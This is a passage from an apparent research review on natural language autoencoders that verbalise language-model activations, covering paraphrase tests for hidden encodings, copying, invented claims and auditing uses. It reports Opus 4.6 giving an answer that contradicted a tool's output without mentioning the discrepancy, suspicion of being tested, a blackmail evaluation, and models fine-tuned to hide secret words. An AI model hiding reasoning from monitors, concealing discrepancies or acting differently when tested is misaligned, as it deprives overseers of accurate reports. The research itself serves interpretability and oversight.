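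Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the paraphrase test on one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. A model not involved in the training reworded each description. This damaged the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as much as substituting the description of a different conversation. However, the rewording model also belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, so a convention based on how Qwen2.5 models tend to write might have survived.

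These tests can detect a code that depends on wording, word order or language, but not one that depends on content. If the verbaliser writes "marbles" for any small objects that someone counts, and the reconstructor has learned this, translating the word into French will barely affect the reconstruction. The tests show that most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words, but the explanation can still be false.

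The warm start and the penalty for drifting from it are the main protections at present, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimisation would eventually overcome them. Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, has said that adding the rewrites to training would be a reasonable precaution. The verbaliser could then gain little from unusual wording, because its descriptions would be paraphrased before they reached the reconstructor.

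### Copying the source text

A verbaliser can also score well by writing out the source text. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that turned the source text into the activation, so it can very easily rebuild the activation from that text. Chalnev argues that the reward therefore goes to any text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original, whether or not the text describes that state. Many of the outputs of Chalnev's own verbaliser read like guesses at the words around the activation.

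Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some copying in their autoencoders' descriptions, sometimes of whole sentences, but it doesn't dominate. The descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, too few to copy many of the training texts in full. The researchers suggest that under this limit, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does.

The length limit seems to protect only weakly against copying, though, because a verbaliser can get most of the benefit by copying a few words. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. Their descriptions can be 150 tokens long, so 12 copied tokens would take up less than a tenth of a description.

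The same experiment suggests that verbalisers copy when they can, but usually can't recover the exact words from a single activation. Bazzani and Mossing built a variant whose verbaliser receives the activations at 12 consecutive positions and whose reconstructor rebuilds the last one. On average, its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. If this explanation is right, more capable verbalisers may copy more.

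The variant with 12 positions reached an FVE of about 0.8, well above the 0.64 from the last 12 tokens alone, so its descriptions also conveyed information beyond those tokens. It did about as well as the standard version on most tests and was better at dating old prose. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that copying isn't currently a major problem.

Chalnev would like to try a reconstructor that isn't derived from the target model, since it would have no built-in ability to turn the source text into the right activation. It would still have to learn to use text as input, and Chalnev is unsure whether learning to do so would bring the problem back.

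### One activation in a thousand

Chalnev tested whether descriptions are specific enough to identify their activations. For each of 1,000 activations, the verbaliser wrote a description, the reconstructor turned it into a vector, and Chalnev looked for the closest match to that vector among the 1,000. The closest match was the original activation in 95.7 per cent of cases, and the original was among the five closest in 99.1 per cent. Random guessing would pick the original 0.1 per cent of the time.

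Finding one item among 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, and a topic, a type of text and a few characteristic words can easily supply that much. In one of Chalnev's examples, the text is about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description is about Sarah giving away marbles. If no other text in the pool is about someone giving away countable objects, this description will still lead to the right activation. The reconstructor that does the matching was also trained with the verbaliser, so any errors they share won't lower the score. Chalnev treats the result mainly as a sign that the round trip works.

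Denamganaï separates two tasks, identifying an activation and telling a true description of it from a false one, and tested the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder on both. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation won. In the first test, 40 descriptions each competed with descriptions of eight other conversations, and the 40 won all 320 comparisons.

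The second test compared the description with copies in which one claim had been changed, for example from trademark to copyright. A judge model confirmed that the meaning had changed, and the new content appeared nowhere in the conversation. The original description won 60.2 per cent of the time over 35 conversations, which isn't clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from chance, given a standard error of 6.7 points. Two descriptions that differ in a word or two produce nearly the same vector, and the reconstructor is never trained to rank one above the other.

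The test treats the original description as true, an assumption Denamganaï states openly. But verbalisers often get details wrong, and when the original claim is false, the test compares two false claims. On those comparisons, even a reconstructor that recognises true claims perfectly would be expected to score about 50 per cent. The experiment supports the distinction between identifying and describing, but it probably understates how well the reconstructor can tell true claims from false ones.

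### Starting points for activation oracles

Even if the descriptions are unreliable, learning to write them might teach a verbaliser to read activations and so prepare it to answer questions as an activation oracle. The comparison of fine-tuned Opus 4.6 verbalisers gives this idea only limited support, since reconstruction training didn't reliably produce a better oracle than training on the summaries alone.

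Training on the preceding text was often competitive with reconstruction training. It also takes less compute, because it needs only one model and ordinary supervised learning, while an autoencoder needs a warm start for two models and then reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that reconstruction training isn't currently the most practical way to train a strong oracle.

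Too much training on source text can be harmful, however. The oracles that ignored the question after two million or more sequences apparently did so because the later training on questions had not overridden their tendency to write out the preceding tokens. Karvonen and colleagues mix questions with source text from the start, which may help prevent this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest mixing questions into reconstruction training in the same way.

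The researchers are cautious about the whole comparison because they used a single, narrow set of questions and the oracles gave made-up answers in a confident tone. For example, when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation of why a brand name is easy to remember.

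## False statements about the text and whether training removes them

Readers can check a verbaliser's statements about the source text, and many turn out to be false. For example, when the Opus 4.6 verbaliser described an activation from the couplet about the carrot, it quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Anthropic gives this example in its announcement and notes that such inventions are easy to catch by looking at the text. Claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong just as often, but nobody can look those up. False statements about the text therefore matter mostly as evidence of how far to trust claims about the reasoning.

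### Why a well-trained verbaliser invents details

A verbaliser trained on text-derived targets will invent details even if its training goes perfectly, because it has to guess whatever it can't read from the activation. Suppose it can tell that a passage is about a court official in sixteenth-century Korea, and four names fit, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A sampled name is right with probability $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$, while always choosing the most likely name would be right 40 per cent of the time. Either way, the verbaliser states the name as a fact, because names appear as facts in the texts and summaries it learned from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample their descriptions at a temperature of 1, drawing each word according to the verbaliser's own probabilities, so the lower figure is the relevant one for their verbalisers, at least at the end of the warm start.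 A description with three independent details of this kind would get all three right less than 3 per cent of the time.

The error rate depends on how much the matching texts agree. If 90 per cent of them share one theme and the other 10 per cent share another, a sampled theme is right 82 per cent of the time. False statements should therefore be most common among specific details, and the false details should be of the right kind. For example, an explanation might name the wrong Korean official rather than a brand of car.

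The sampling account also explains why a repeated claim deserves more trust. If half the claims in a set are like the name above and half are like the theme, a single sample is right 56 per cent of the time. Two samples agree on the name only 30 per cent of the time but on the theme 82 per cent, so most of the claims they agree on are themes, and those a pair agrees on are right 74 per cent of the time. For any one name, though, repetition helps very little. If two samples name the same official, they have a 33 per cent chance of being right instead of 30, and no number of further samples can raise that above 40.

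More training reduces false statements if it lets the verbaliser extract more information from the vector, because fewer texts are then consistent with that information. Once the verbaliser extracts everything it can, further training on the same target doesn't change how often it guesses.

Reconstruction training doesn't necessarily end the guessing, because the penalty for drifting from the warm start preserves some of it, and a false name can remain if it improves the reconstruction.

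### Anthropic's check of individual claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the Opus 4.6 verbaliser on text similar to pretraining data. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the claims in each description that someone could check against the text, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by how specific they were. The researchers consider this judge generally reliable, though it sometimes puts claims in the wrong category.

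Claims about themes, such as that the text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty, were true 64 per cent of the time. Claims naming an entity, such as a particular king, were true 28 per cent of the time, and claims about details, such as quotations, 24 per cent of the time. The sampling account predicts this order. More than a third of the broadest claims were still false, so reading for themes reduces the problem but does not remove it.

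Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the verbaliser produced the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's official annals, so such a passage would be likely to mention it. The target model may also have represented the annals internally, since a model processing text about Korean records may well represent the most famous ones, but the judge can establish only that the title is missing from the text.

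Consistent with this, the descriptions generally agreed well with the sparse autoencoder dictionary directions that were active in the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agreement is hard to measure precisely, because the verbaliser's claims are often more specific than the broad concepts the directions represent. For example, a reader could use an active direction for Korean history to confirm the topic of a description, but not the name of the king it mentions.

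To test whether repetition indicates truth, the researchers ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This may be partly because claims about themes are more accurate than quotations and also persist more from token to token. Neighbouring activations also share much of their content, so the same error may appear in all ten descriptions. The researchers still found recurrence useful in practice, and they give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several positions.

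They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. If the reconstructor used only accurate information, deleting a false claim would not make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and among the false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any single claim. The second pattern also shows that some false claims improve the reconstruction, so training the verbaliser to improve it can reinforce those claims.

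The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reconstruction training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the training probably doesn't encourage false claims directly, though they would have expected it to reduce them, since true claims help reconstruction much more. The flat rate is also somewhat puzzling on the sampling account, because the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, and a verbaliser that extracts more information from the vector should have to guess less. The verbaliser may be using the extra information to make more specific claims, which are harder to get right.

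### Invented patients

Zhao and colleagues provide a cleaner test of invented names in their work on AVPO, which trains an inverter to write out the source text and then improves it with preferences. They had a language model condense medical examinees' notes about ten fictitious patients into 250 sentences, 25 per patient. Every sentence includes a name, age, sex and main complaint, and 187 also include a further finding, such as a medication. The verbalisers, which had not been trained on this collection, received Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of each sentence.

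The other methods answered "What is the patient's name?" directly from the activation, while a separate model answered from the inverter's text. Zhao and colleagues counted a name as invented if the answer gave any other name, an initial or a placeholder.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Main complaint | Further finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
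| Activation oracle | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| LatentQA | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| AVPO, cross-entropy only | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| AVPO, four rounds of preferences | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Answering model with no text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The question-trained verbalisers invented a name in 87 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the inverter. But the inverter recovered almost no names either. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a conservative failure, in which the inverter omits missing details instead of making them up.

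The sampling account explains the behaviour of the question-trained verbalisers well. The model that wrote their training questions was instructed to write answers that the text supports, so the verbalisers had little chance to learn that a question may have no answer. When asked for a patient's name, a verbaliser assigns nearly all the probability to names, and if the activation gives little indication of the right name, it outputs a common one. For example, two of the three verbalisers gave the name "Ms. Smith" for a Ms Montgomery.

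Even the correct answers may be partly luck. One of the ten patients appears to be a Mr Smith. If so, a verbaliser that answered "Smith" to every question would be right for about a tenth of the sentences, more than any method in the table.

The inverter's low rate also fits the account, but it is less reassuring than it looks. The inverter trained on general text, in which a sentence about a patient often begins with something like "A 45-year-old woman presented with". A verbaliser that matches these texts will usually leave out the name, whether or not the activation contains one, and it should still invent the kinds of detail that the texts include.

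The published examples suggest that the inverter trained with cross-entropy also makes false statements about the text. For a text about a 17-year-old boy with one day of chest pain, it described a two-day history of sore throat and fever and a swollen lymph node in the left armpit. For one about a woman who had slept badly since her son's death, it described two years of difficulty swallowing. The question-trained verbalisers made the same kind of specific, unsupported statements about names.

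The comparison also favours the inverter. The model that answers questions for the inverter can reply that the text doesn't mention a name, and when given no text it invents no names. The competing methods had no text to consult and hadn't been trained to decline to answer. Including some unanswerable questions in their training would show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the form of the test.

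The activation oracle's figure of 99 per cent includes answers that an auditor would not mistake for a patient's name. In two of the three published examples, it answered "NAME_1", which looks like a placeholder from anonymised chat logs but counts as invented under the scoring rule.

For a patient called Mrs Wicks, the inverter wrote "GD" after preference training, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gave "Mrs. GD", and the other two verbalisers gave "Mrs. G". These answers are difficult to explain as guesses, because they are unlikely defaults and the verbalisers gave other names to other patients. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the activation seems to contain something that verbalisers decode as this token, even though it doesn't match the source. All four had trained on the same corpus, so they may have learned the same wrong association. In that case, agreement between verbalisers would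 be weaker evidence for a claim than it appears.

Zhao and colleagues' second unfamiliar collection consists of 250 harmful requests in ten categories, where the theme matters most. After preference training, the inverter's answers about the category scored 0.78, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 for competing methods and 0.85 for answers based on the original request. In one request, a user asked whether to take a herb that an unaccredited practitioner had recommended online as a cure for all illnesses. With cross-entropy training alone, the inverter's output was about a friend's supplement called "NeuroBoost". After preference training, it was about an unspecified new health product that the user did not know whether to trust. The second version is vaguer but more accurate, and the judge gave it 0.75, compared with 0 for the first.

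### Starting from false summaries

Later training may remove false statements that come from the targets. Mentions of Carthage, which researchers added to the warm-start summaries, are an easy case. They chose Carthage because Qwen2.5-7B almost certainly has no bias towards it, so any mention in a description would have to come from the summaries. By the end of reconstruction training, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage. Neither praised it, and one referred to Carthage College.

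False statements about the text are a harder case. To test them, the same researchers asked Claude to work out the features a model would use to continue each passage, and then to write related nonsense instead, making every statement false.

Claude mostly complied. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude falsely wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages and that "wheat" belonged to a list of exactly seven grains, with "barley" next. It still quoted the last word correctly, as it did in almost every case.

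The researchers then trained one autoencoder on these summaries and an otherwise identical control on ordinary ones. They used 20,000 web documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's recipe for this model. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and scored each from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The researchers call the true claims "plausible", because a claim that is true of the text may still be wrong about the model's computation.

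| | Started on ordinary summaries | Started on false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reconstruction training nearly eliminated the disadvantage in FVE, but it did very little to correct the false statements. The falsely started verbaliser became slightly more truthful, though not steadily, and still ended with about a tenth of the control's share of plausible claims. Someone who compared only FVE would consider the two autoencoders almost equally good.

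The share of the control's claims that were plausible fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent while its reconstructions improved, so reconstruction training made an ordinary verbaliser less accurate about the text. Anthropic found no such decline for Opus 4.6. The difference could come from the target model, the amount of data or the judge. Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and its autoencoder made true claims much more often even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

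The two Qwen autoencoders sometimes wrote descriptions of similar quality. One test passage recommends doing a set of leg exercises by hand straight after using a squat machine, and it breaks off at "exer", partway through the word "exercise". The control described it as marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly and disabled people. The falsely started verbaliser described a book about designing exercise programmes. Both picked up the theme of exercise and the unfinished word but got nearly everything else wrong.

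### How false descriptions can rebuild the right vector

The researchers suggest two explanations for how an autoencoder can reconstruct activations so well from mostly false claims.

One explanation is that a few true fragments account for most of the FVE. Claude's false summaries almost always quoted the last word correctly, and the autoencoder trained on only the last paragraphs of ordinary summaries reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the control's, after 540 iterations instead of the full 780. If the end of the text alone is enough for that, the other paragraphs can contain almost anything with little effect on the score. Bazzani and Mossing's result for the last 12 tokens also supports this explanation.

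The other is that the false statements follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to describe passages about textiles as being about pottery, then "pottery" identifies a textile passage as reliably as "textiles" would. The prompt made such patterns likely by asking for nonsense related to the true features. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences written by another model picks up that model's favourite animal, even though the numbers seem unrelated to animals. Claude's choice of false statements might similarly carry information about the passage that no reader would notice.

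A later experiment by the same team shows how little the starting point affects FVE after training. They started an autoencoder on quotations of the text's last 64 tokens instead of summaries. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 from the exact tokens, but only 0.19 from the verbaliser's output, because the verbaliser recovered the tokens so poorly. A new control started on ordinary summaries reached 0.35 from its verbaliser's output. After reconstruction training, the two autoencoders were indistinguishable at about 0.67.

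The descriptions they produced were very different. For a passage about paleo diet recipes, the quoting verbaliser wrote a rambling imitation of a paleo cookbook that ended on the correct last word, "macaron". For a passage of Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote about educating the young in friendship, in a suitably old-fashioned style. This was a quick experiment that the team hadn't examined thoroughly, but if the result holds up, false summaries, true summaries and attempted quotations all lead to nearly the same FVE.

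*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B, offers some evidence about which words the reconstructor uses. A judge model rated about 90 per cent of the verbaliser's specific claims (names, numbers and quotations) as unsupported by the text. The author then rewrote 400 descriptions in two ways. Swapping the specifics for others of the same type, such as Bing Maps for Stripe Payment, lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Changing the topics and styles while keeping the specifics lowered it by 0.072. On an autoencoder released by Anthropic, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

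The author concludes that the false details carry most of the information. That would support the idea of a learned pattern, since the reconstructor can respond to "James" in a particular way even if the text says "Mike". However, the swapped details included quotations. Descriptions usually quote the end of the text, and this quotation is often their most accurate and useful part. Some of the large drop may therefore come from replacing true information.

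The result also seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the two tests measure different things. Deleting a claim only removes information, while swapping a name moves the reconstruction in a new direction. A direct test would be to remove the last paragraph from the falsely started autoencoder's descriptions. If FVE fell sharply, the correctly quoted ending would account for most of the score. If FVE barely changed, the false paragraphs must carry information of their own.

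### How far the false-summary result can be trusted

The false-summary experiment used one fairly small and old model, a small set of documents and one run for each kind of summary. A larger verbaliser might recover more of the text and so make fewer false statements about it. The comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests this, although the judges and the method of sorting claims differed.

The judge is another weak point. It was told to give partial credit generously, skip claims it couldn't assess and score nonsensical claims as 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declines steadily during reconstruction training. If that happened here, part of the fall from 21 to 7.6 per cent may come from claims that stopped making sense rather than claims that became false. Garbled descriptions don't help readers either, but they would need a different remedy.

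The 0.7 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the published examples. In the exercise passage, the falsely started verbaliser correctly wrote that the text ends in the unfinished word "exer". If most of its descriptions contained one true claim of this kind, the share of plausible claims should be well above 1 per cent. The judge may have scored a whole statement as false when only its prediction of the following words was wrong. This would affect both autoencoders, so the gap between their percentages is more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

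No independent group appears to have repeated the false-summary training. Denamganaï cites the result as evidence that a reconstruction objective doesn't select against false claims, and notes that the researchers did not address whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. In Denamganaï's own test, the reconstructor could barely distinguish a description from a copy with one claim changed, which is consistent with that reading. The forum post's figure of 90 per cent for unsupported specifics comes from a different and larger model, so at least the high error rate doesn't seem specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

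### Rewarding true statements

If reconstruction training neither rewards nor penalises false statements, an obvious remedy is to add a penalty for them. *Fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* added a score for the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the source text. If the description contains Jake and 17 and the text contains only Jake, the score is 0.5. After 800 further training steps, the average score on unseen texts rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419.

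Ten model judges chose the descriptions from the new training 83.6 per cent of the time. When they compared descriptions from before and after ordinary reconstruction training, they chose the later ones 54.5 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

The verbaliser replaced or dropped many of its false specifics while FVE stayed the same, so reconstruction had not depended on them and had done little to favour true specifics over false ones. However, a verbaliser can improve its score for false specifics by naming fewer things, and a description that swaps the roles of two people still gets full marks if both names occur in the text. The experiment also involved only one model, whose FVE was well below the 0.6 to 0.8 of the Claude autoencoders.

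Bazzani and Mossing tried a broader version on Qwen3-8B. They continued three training runs of one autoencoder design, each with a different random seed, for 50 iterations beyond the usual 500. During these iterations, a judge model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. Verifiable claims became substantially more accurate, and most other test scores did not clearly get worse.

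When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Simple arithmetic shows why this is likely. Suppose a true claim earns one point and a false claim costs one. Naming the likeliest of the four Korean officials, with a 40 per cent chance of being right, then earns $0.4-0.6=-0.2$ points on average, so the verbaliser does better to name nobody. More generally, if a true claim earns $r$ and a false one costs $c$, a claim is worth making only if its probability of being true exceeds

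$$\frac{c}{r+c}.$$

The verbaliser therefore learns to keep to safe generalities when the penalty is heavy and goes on guessing when it is light. Neither penalty enables it to read more from the activation. To limit the vagueness, Bazzani and Mossing apply the reward only briefly at the end of training, so the descriptions have less time to become vague.

The only clear drawback of the brief version was lower sensitivity to steering, in which researchers add a concept to the activation. A likely reason is that the added concept isn't in the text. A verbaliser that reports the concept describes the activation correctly, but a judge who checks the report against the text will tend to mark it as false.

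## What the model computes but the text does not say

Researchers can't use the source text to confirm a report about something that the target model worked out, planned or learned in fine-tuning. Instead, they train a probe on the same activations, intervene on the target model, or plant the information themselves so that they know the right answer. In these tests, verbalisers for small open models often miss information that a probe can find. Verbalisers for Claude have reported several things that other evidence at least partly supports.

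### Products and probes

Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and took the middle-layer activation at the final space. A verbaliser trained with reconstruction then described the activation. There were 50 problems at each difficulty level.

| Length of the answer | Description gives the exact answer | Description contains the first digit |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 46% | 52% |
| Two digits | 0% | 52% |
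| Three digits | 0% | 24% |

The verbaliser mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem was. Three of those four numbers begin with 1, so some of the correct first digits were probably luck.

To check whether the model had done the multiplication by the middle layer, Chalnev trained a linear probe at the same position. It gave the first digit of the two-digit answers with 100 per cent accuracy. This doesn't quite prove that the model had multiplied. Only 58 ordered pairs of single-digit numbers have a two-digit product, so if the problems were of this kind, the probe could have learned which digit goes with which pair. But in that case the activation would still contain information about the factors, and the verbaliser is a language model that can multiply 4 by 7 itself. It failed to read either the product or the two factors exactly.

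Chalnev also compared the descriptions with probes on yes-or-no questions about ordinary texts. GPT-5 answered each question from the description of the last token's activation.

| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
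| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Language, after training on multilingual text | 99.5% | 78.5% |

The comparison favours the probes because each one learned a single property from labelled examples, while the verbaliser had 128 tokens to describe the whole activation and no access to the question that would follow. A description can fail this test simply because it omits the property.

The language result shows most clearly where the information was lost. The first verbaliser was trained only on English, where naming the language is never useful, and it did no better than chance. A second verbaliser, trained on several languages for the same target model, closed more than half of the gap to the probe. At least that much of the loss therefore occurred in the verbaliser, not in the activation. In Chalnev's matching test, the descriptions nearly always led back to the right activation. Denamganaï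 contrasts this with the probes' lead and takes the two results together as early evidence that reconstruction identifies activations without describing them.

Activation oracles have similar problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests the oracles released for Qwen3 on tasks unlike their training. The oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and when asked for specifics, they confidently made them up. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers words near the activation and paraphrases them.

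### A planned rhyme

The word "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6's description of the carrot couplet is by itself only weak evidence of a plan, because anyone who recovered "carrot" and "grab it" from the vector could guess the rhyme.

The edit that turned the rabbit into a mouse is a stronger test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They added the difference $\Delta$ between the two rebuilt vectors to the activation $h$ at the end of the line:

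$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

Once the strength $\alpha$ reached 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Fewer than 80 per cent of completions ended in either word, because the output partly broke down. One completion ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description in this experiment contains the words "mouse" and "house", so the added vector might make those words more likely even if the model had no plan to change. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the system prompt and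 added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it had without the vector, and more often than it did with a random vector.

The edit can't have worked by promoting the word "mouse" or anything like it, so the descriptions seem to capture something the model uses. But the reward rule is in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that a verbaliser can find information the text lacks. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

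Another experiment replaced the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description. On Opus 4.6 this did not change the rhyme. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The Haiku result is stronger evidence than the steering because it comes from a different intervention and other methods had already found the plan. The failure on Opus may mean only that its autoencoder was at the wrong layer.

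### An answer computed before the tool replied

In another test of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and later relied on that result instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem. The model's answer depended on both this early result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the early result.

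The graph matters because the verbaliser could have solved the problem itself. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a fixed direction in the activation, so its activity can't come from the verbaliser's arithmetic. The descriptions also mentioned deception, first at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive, but the graph doesn't test that interpretation.

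### Beliefs about the user and the situation

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that suggested it. The only obvious cue was the word "vodka" later on, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five conversations where the model answered in a different language each time, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

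The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to guess that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. Reading the conversations alone might not have led them to this guess.

The model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to check, because nobody knows when it occurs. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader check the descriptions of those tokens for references to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if the grader flagged at least one description. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97 per cent of the time.

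By this measure, Anthropic reports signs of suspicion on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, and in 16 per cent of tests of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The figure for ordinary use of claude.ai was under 1 per cent. If the 50 tokens were independent, a rate of 26 per cent would result if only about 0.6 per cent of individual descriptions mentioned a test. So the percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample, and they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

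Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then varied conditions that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker:

- **Evaluations against real use.** The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 internal coding sessions, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers built a vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model is undergoing testing and a matched control prompt. Adding the vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
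- **Realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a question from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

Two of these tests change the text, so a verbaliser that recovered the text and recognised a benchmark would pass them too. One flagged description reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which a person could write from the transcript. The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions that only identify the task's format, but the distinction is subtle.

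Steering is the best of the three checks because the prompts stay the same. Adding the vector shows that the verbaliser can report suspicion when researchers have put it there. The drop after subtracting the vector is more informative because it suggests that the original reports depended on something like this direction in the activations. However, the model writes new responses during steering, so the text still differs somewhat.

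The measure can also miss suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly, partly because it covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it.

### Secrets from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers put a known fact into a model's weights and keep it out of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied the oracles to fine-tuned copies. One group of copies generates hints about a secret word but never outputs it. Another follows a hidden instruction, and a third was fine-tuned on facts about invented people.

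| What the oracle must report | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word (Gemma-2-9B) | 21% | 4%, best earlier interpretability method |
| Hidden instruction (Llama-3.3-70B) | 59% | 52%, best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about invented people (open models) | About 14% | About 5%, untrained model |
| Subject of harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5, earlier comparison method |

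The secret word is the clearest success. The hidden instruction is a weaker test, because the model receives it in base64, a standard text encoding that a reader who knows it can decode. The score of 14 per cent for facts is low, but the models' own ability to use the facts depended on the form of the question. They answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

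The last test used models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. A score of 2 means that an auditor using the oracle's answers identified the subject of the advice but did not detect anything wrong with it. Five of the six models behaved well on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible for them.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the researchers remove much of the influence of the text by running the same neutral prompt through the original and the fine-tuned model, subtracting one activation from the other and having the verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the secret-word models, the descriptions named the word. Each word usually came up more often for the model that held it than for the others. The exceptions were mainly "book" and "song", which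 the verbaliser mentioned for nearly every model.

Further training on such differences, with a bonus for naming the secret, helped the verbaliser name secrets in models it hadn't seen. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, and mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2 per cent. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent, with no gain on secrets that the verbaliser had almost never found before.

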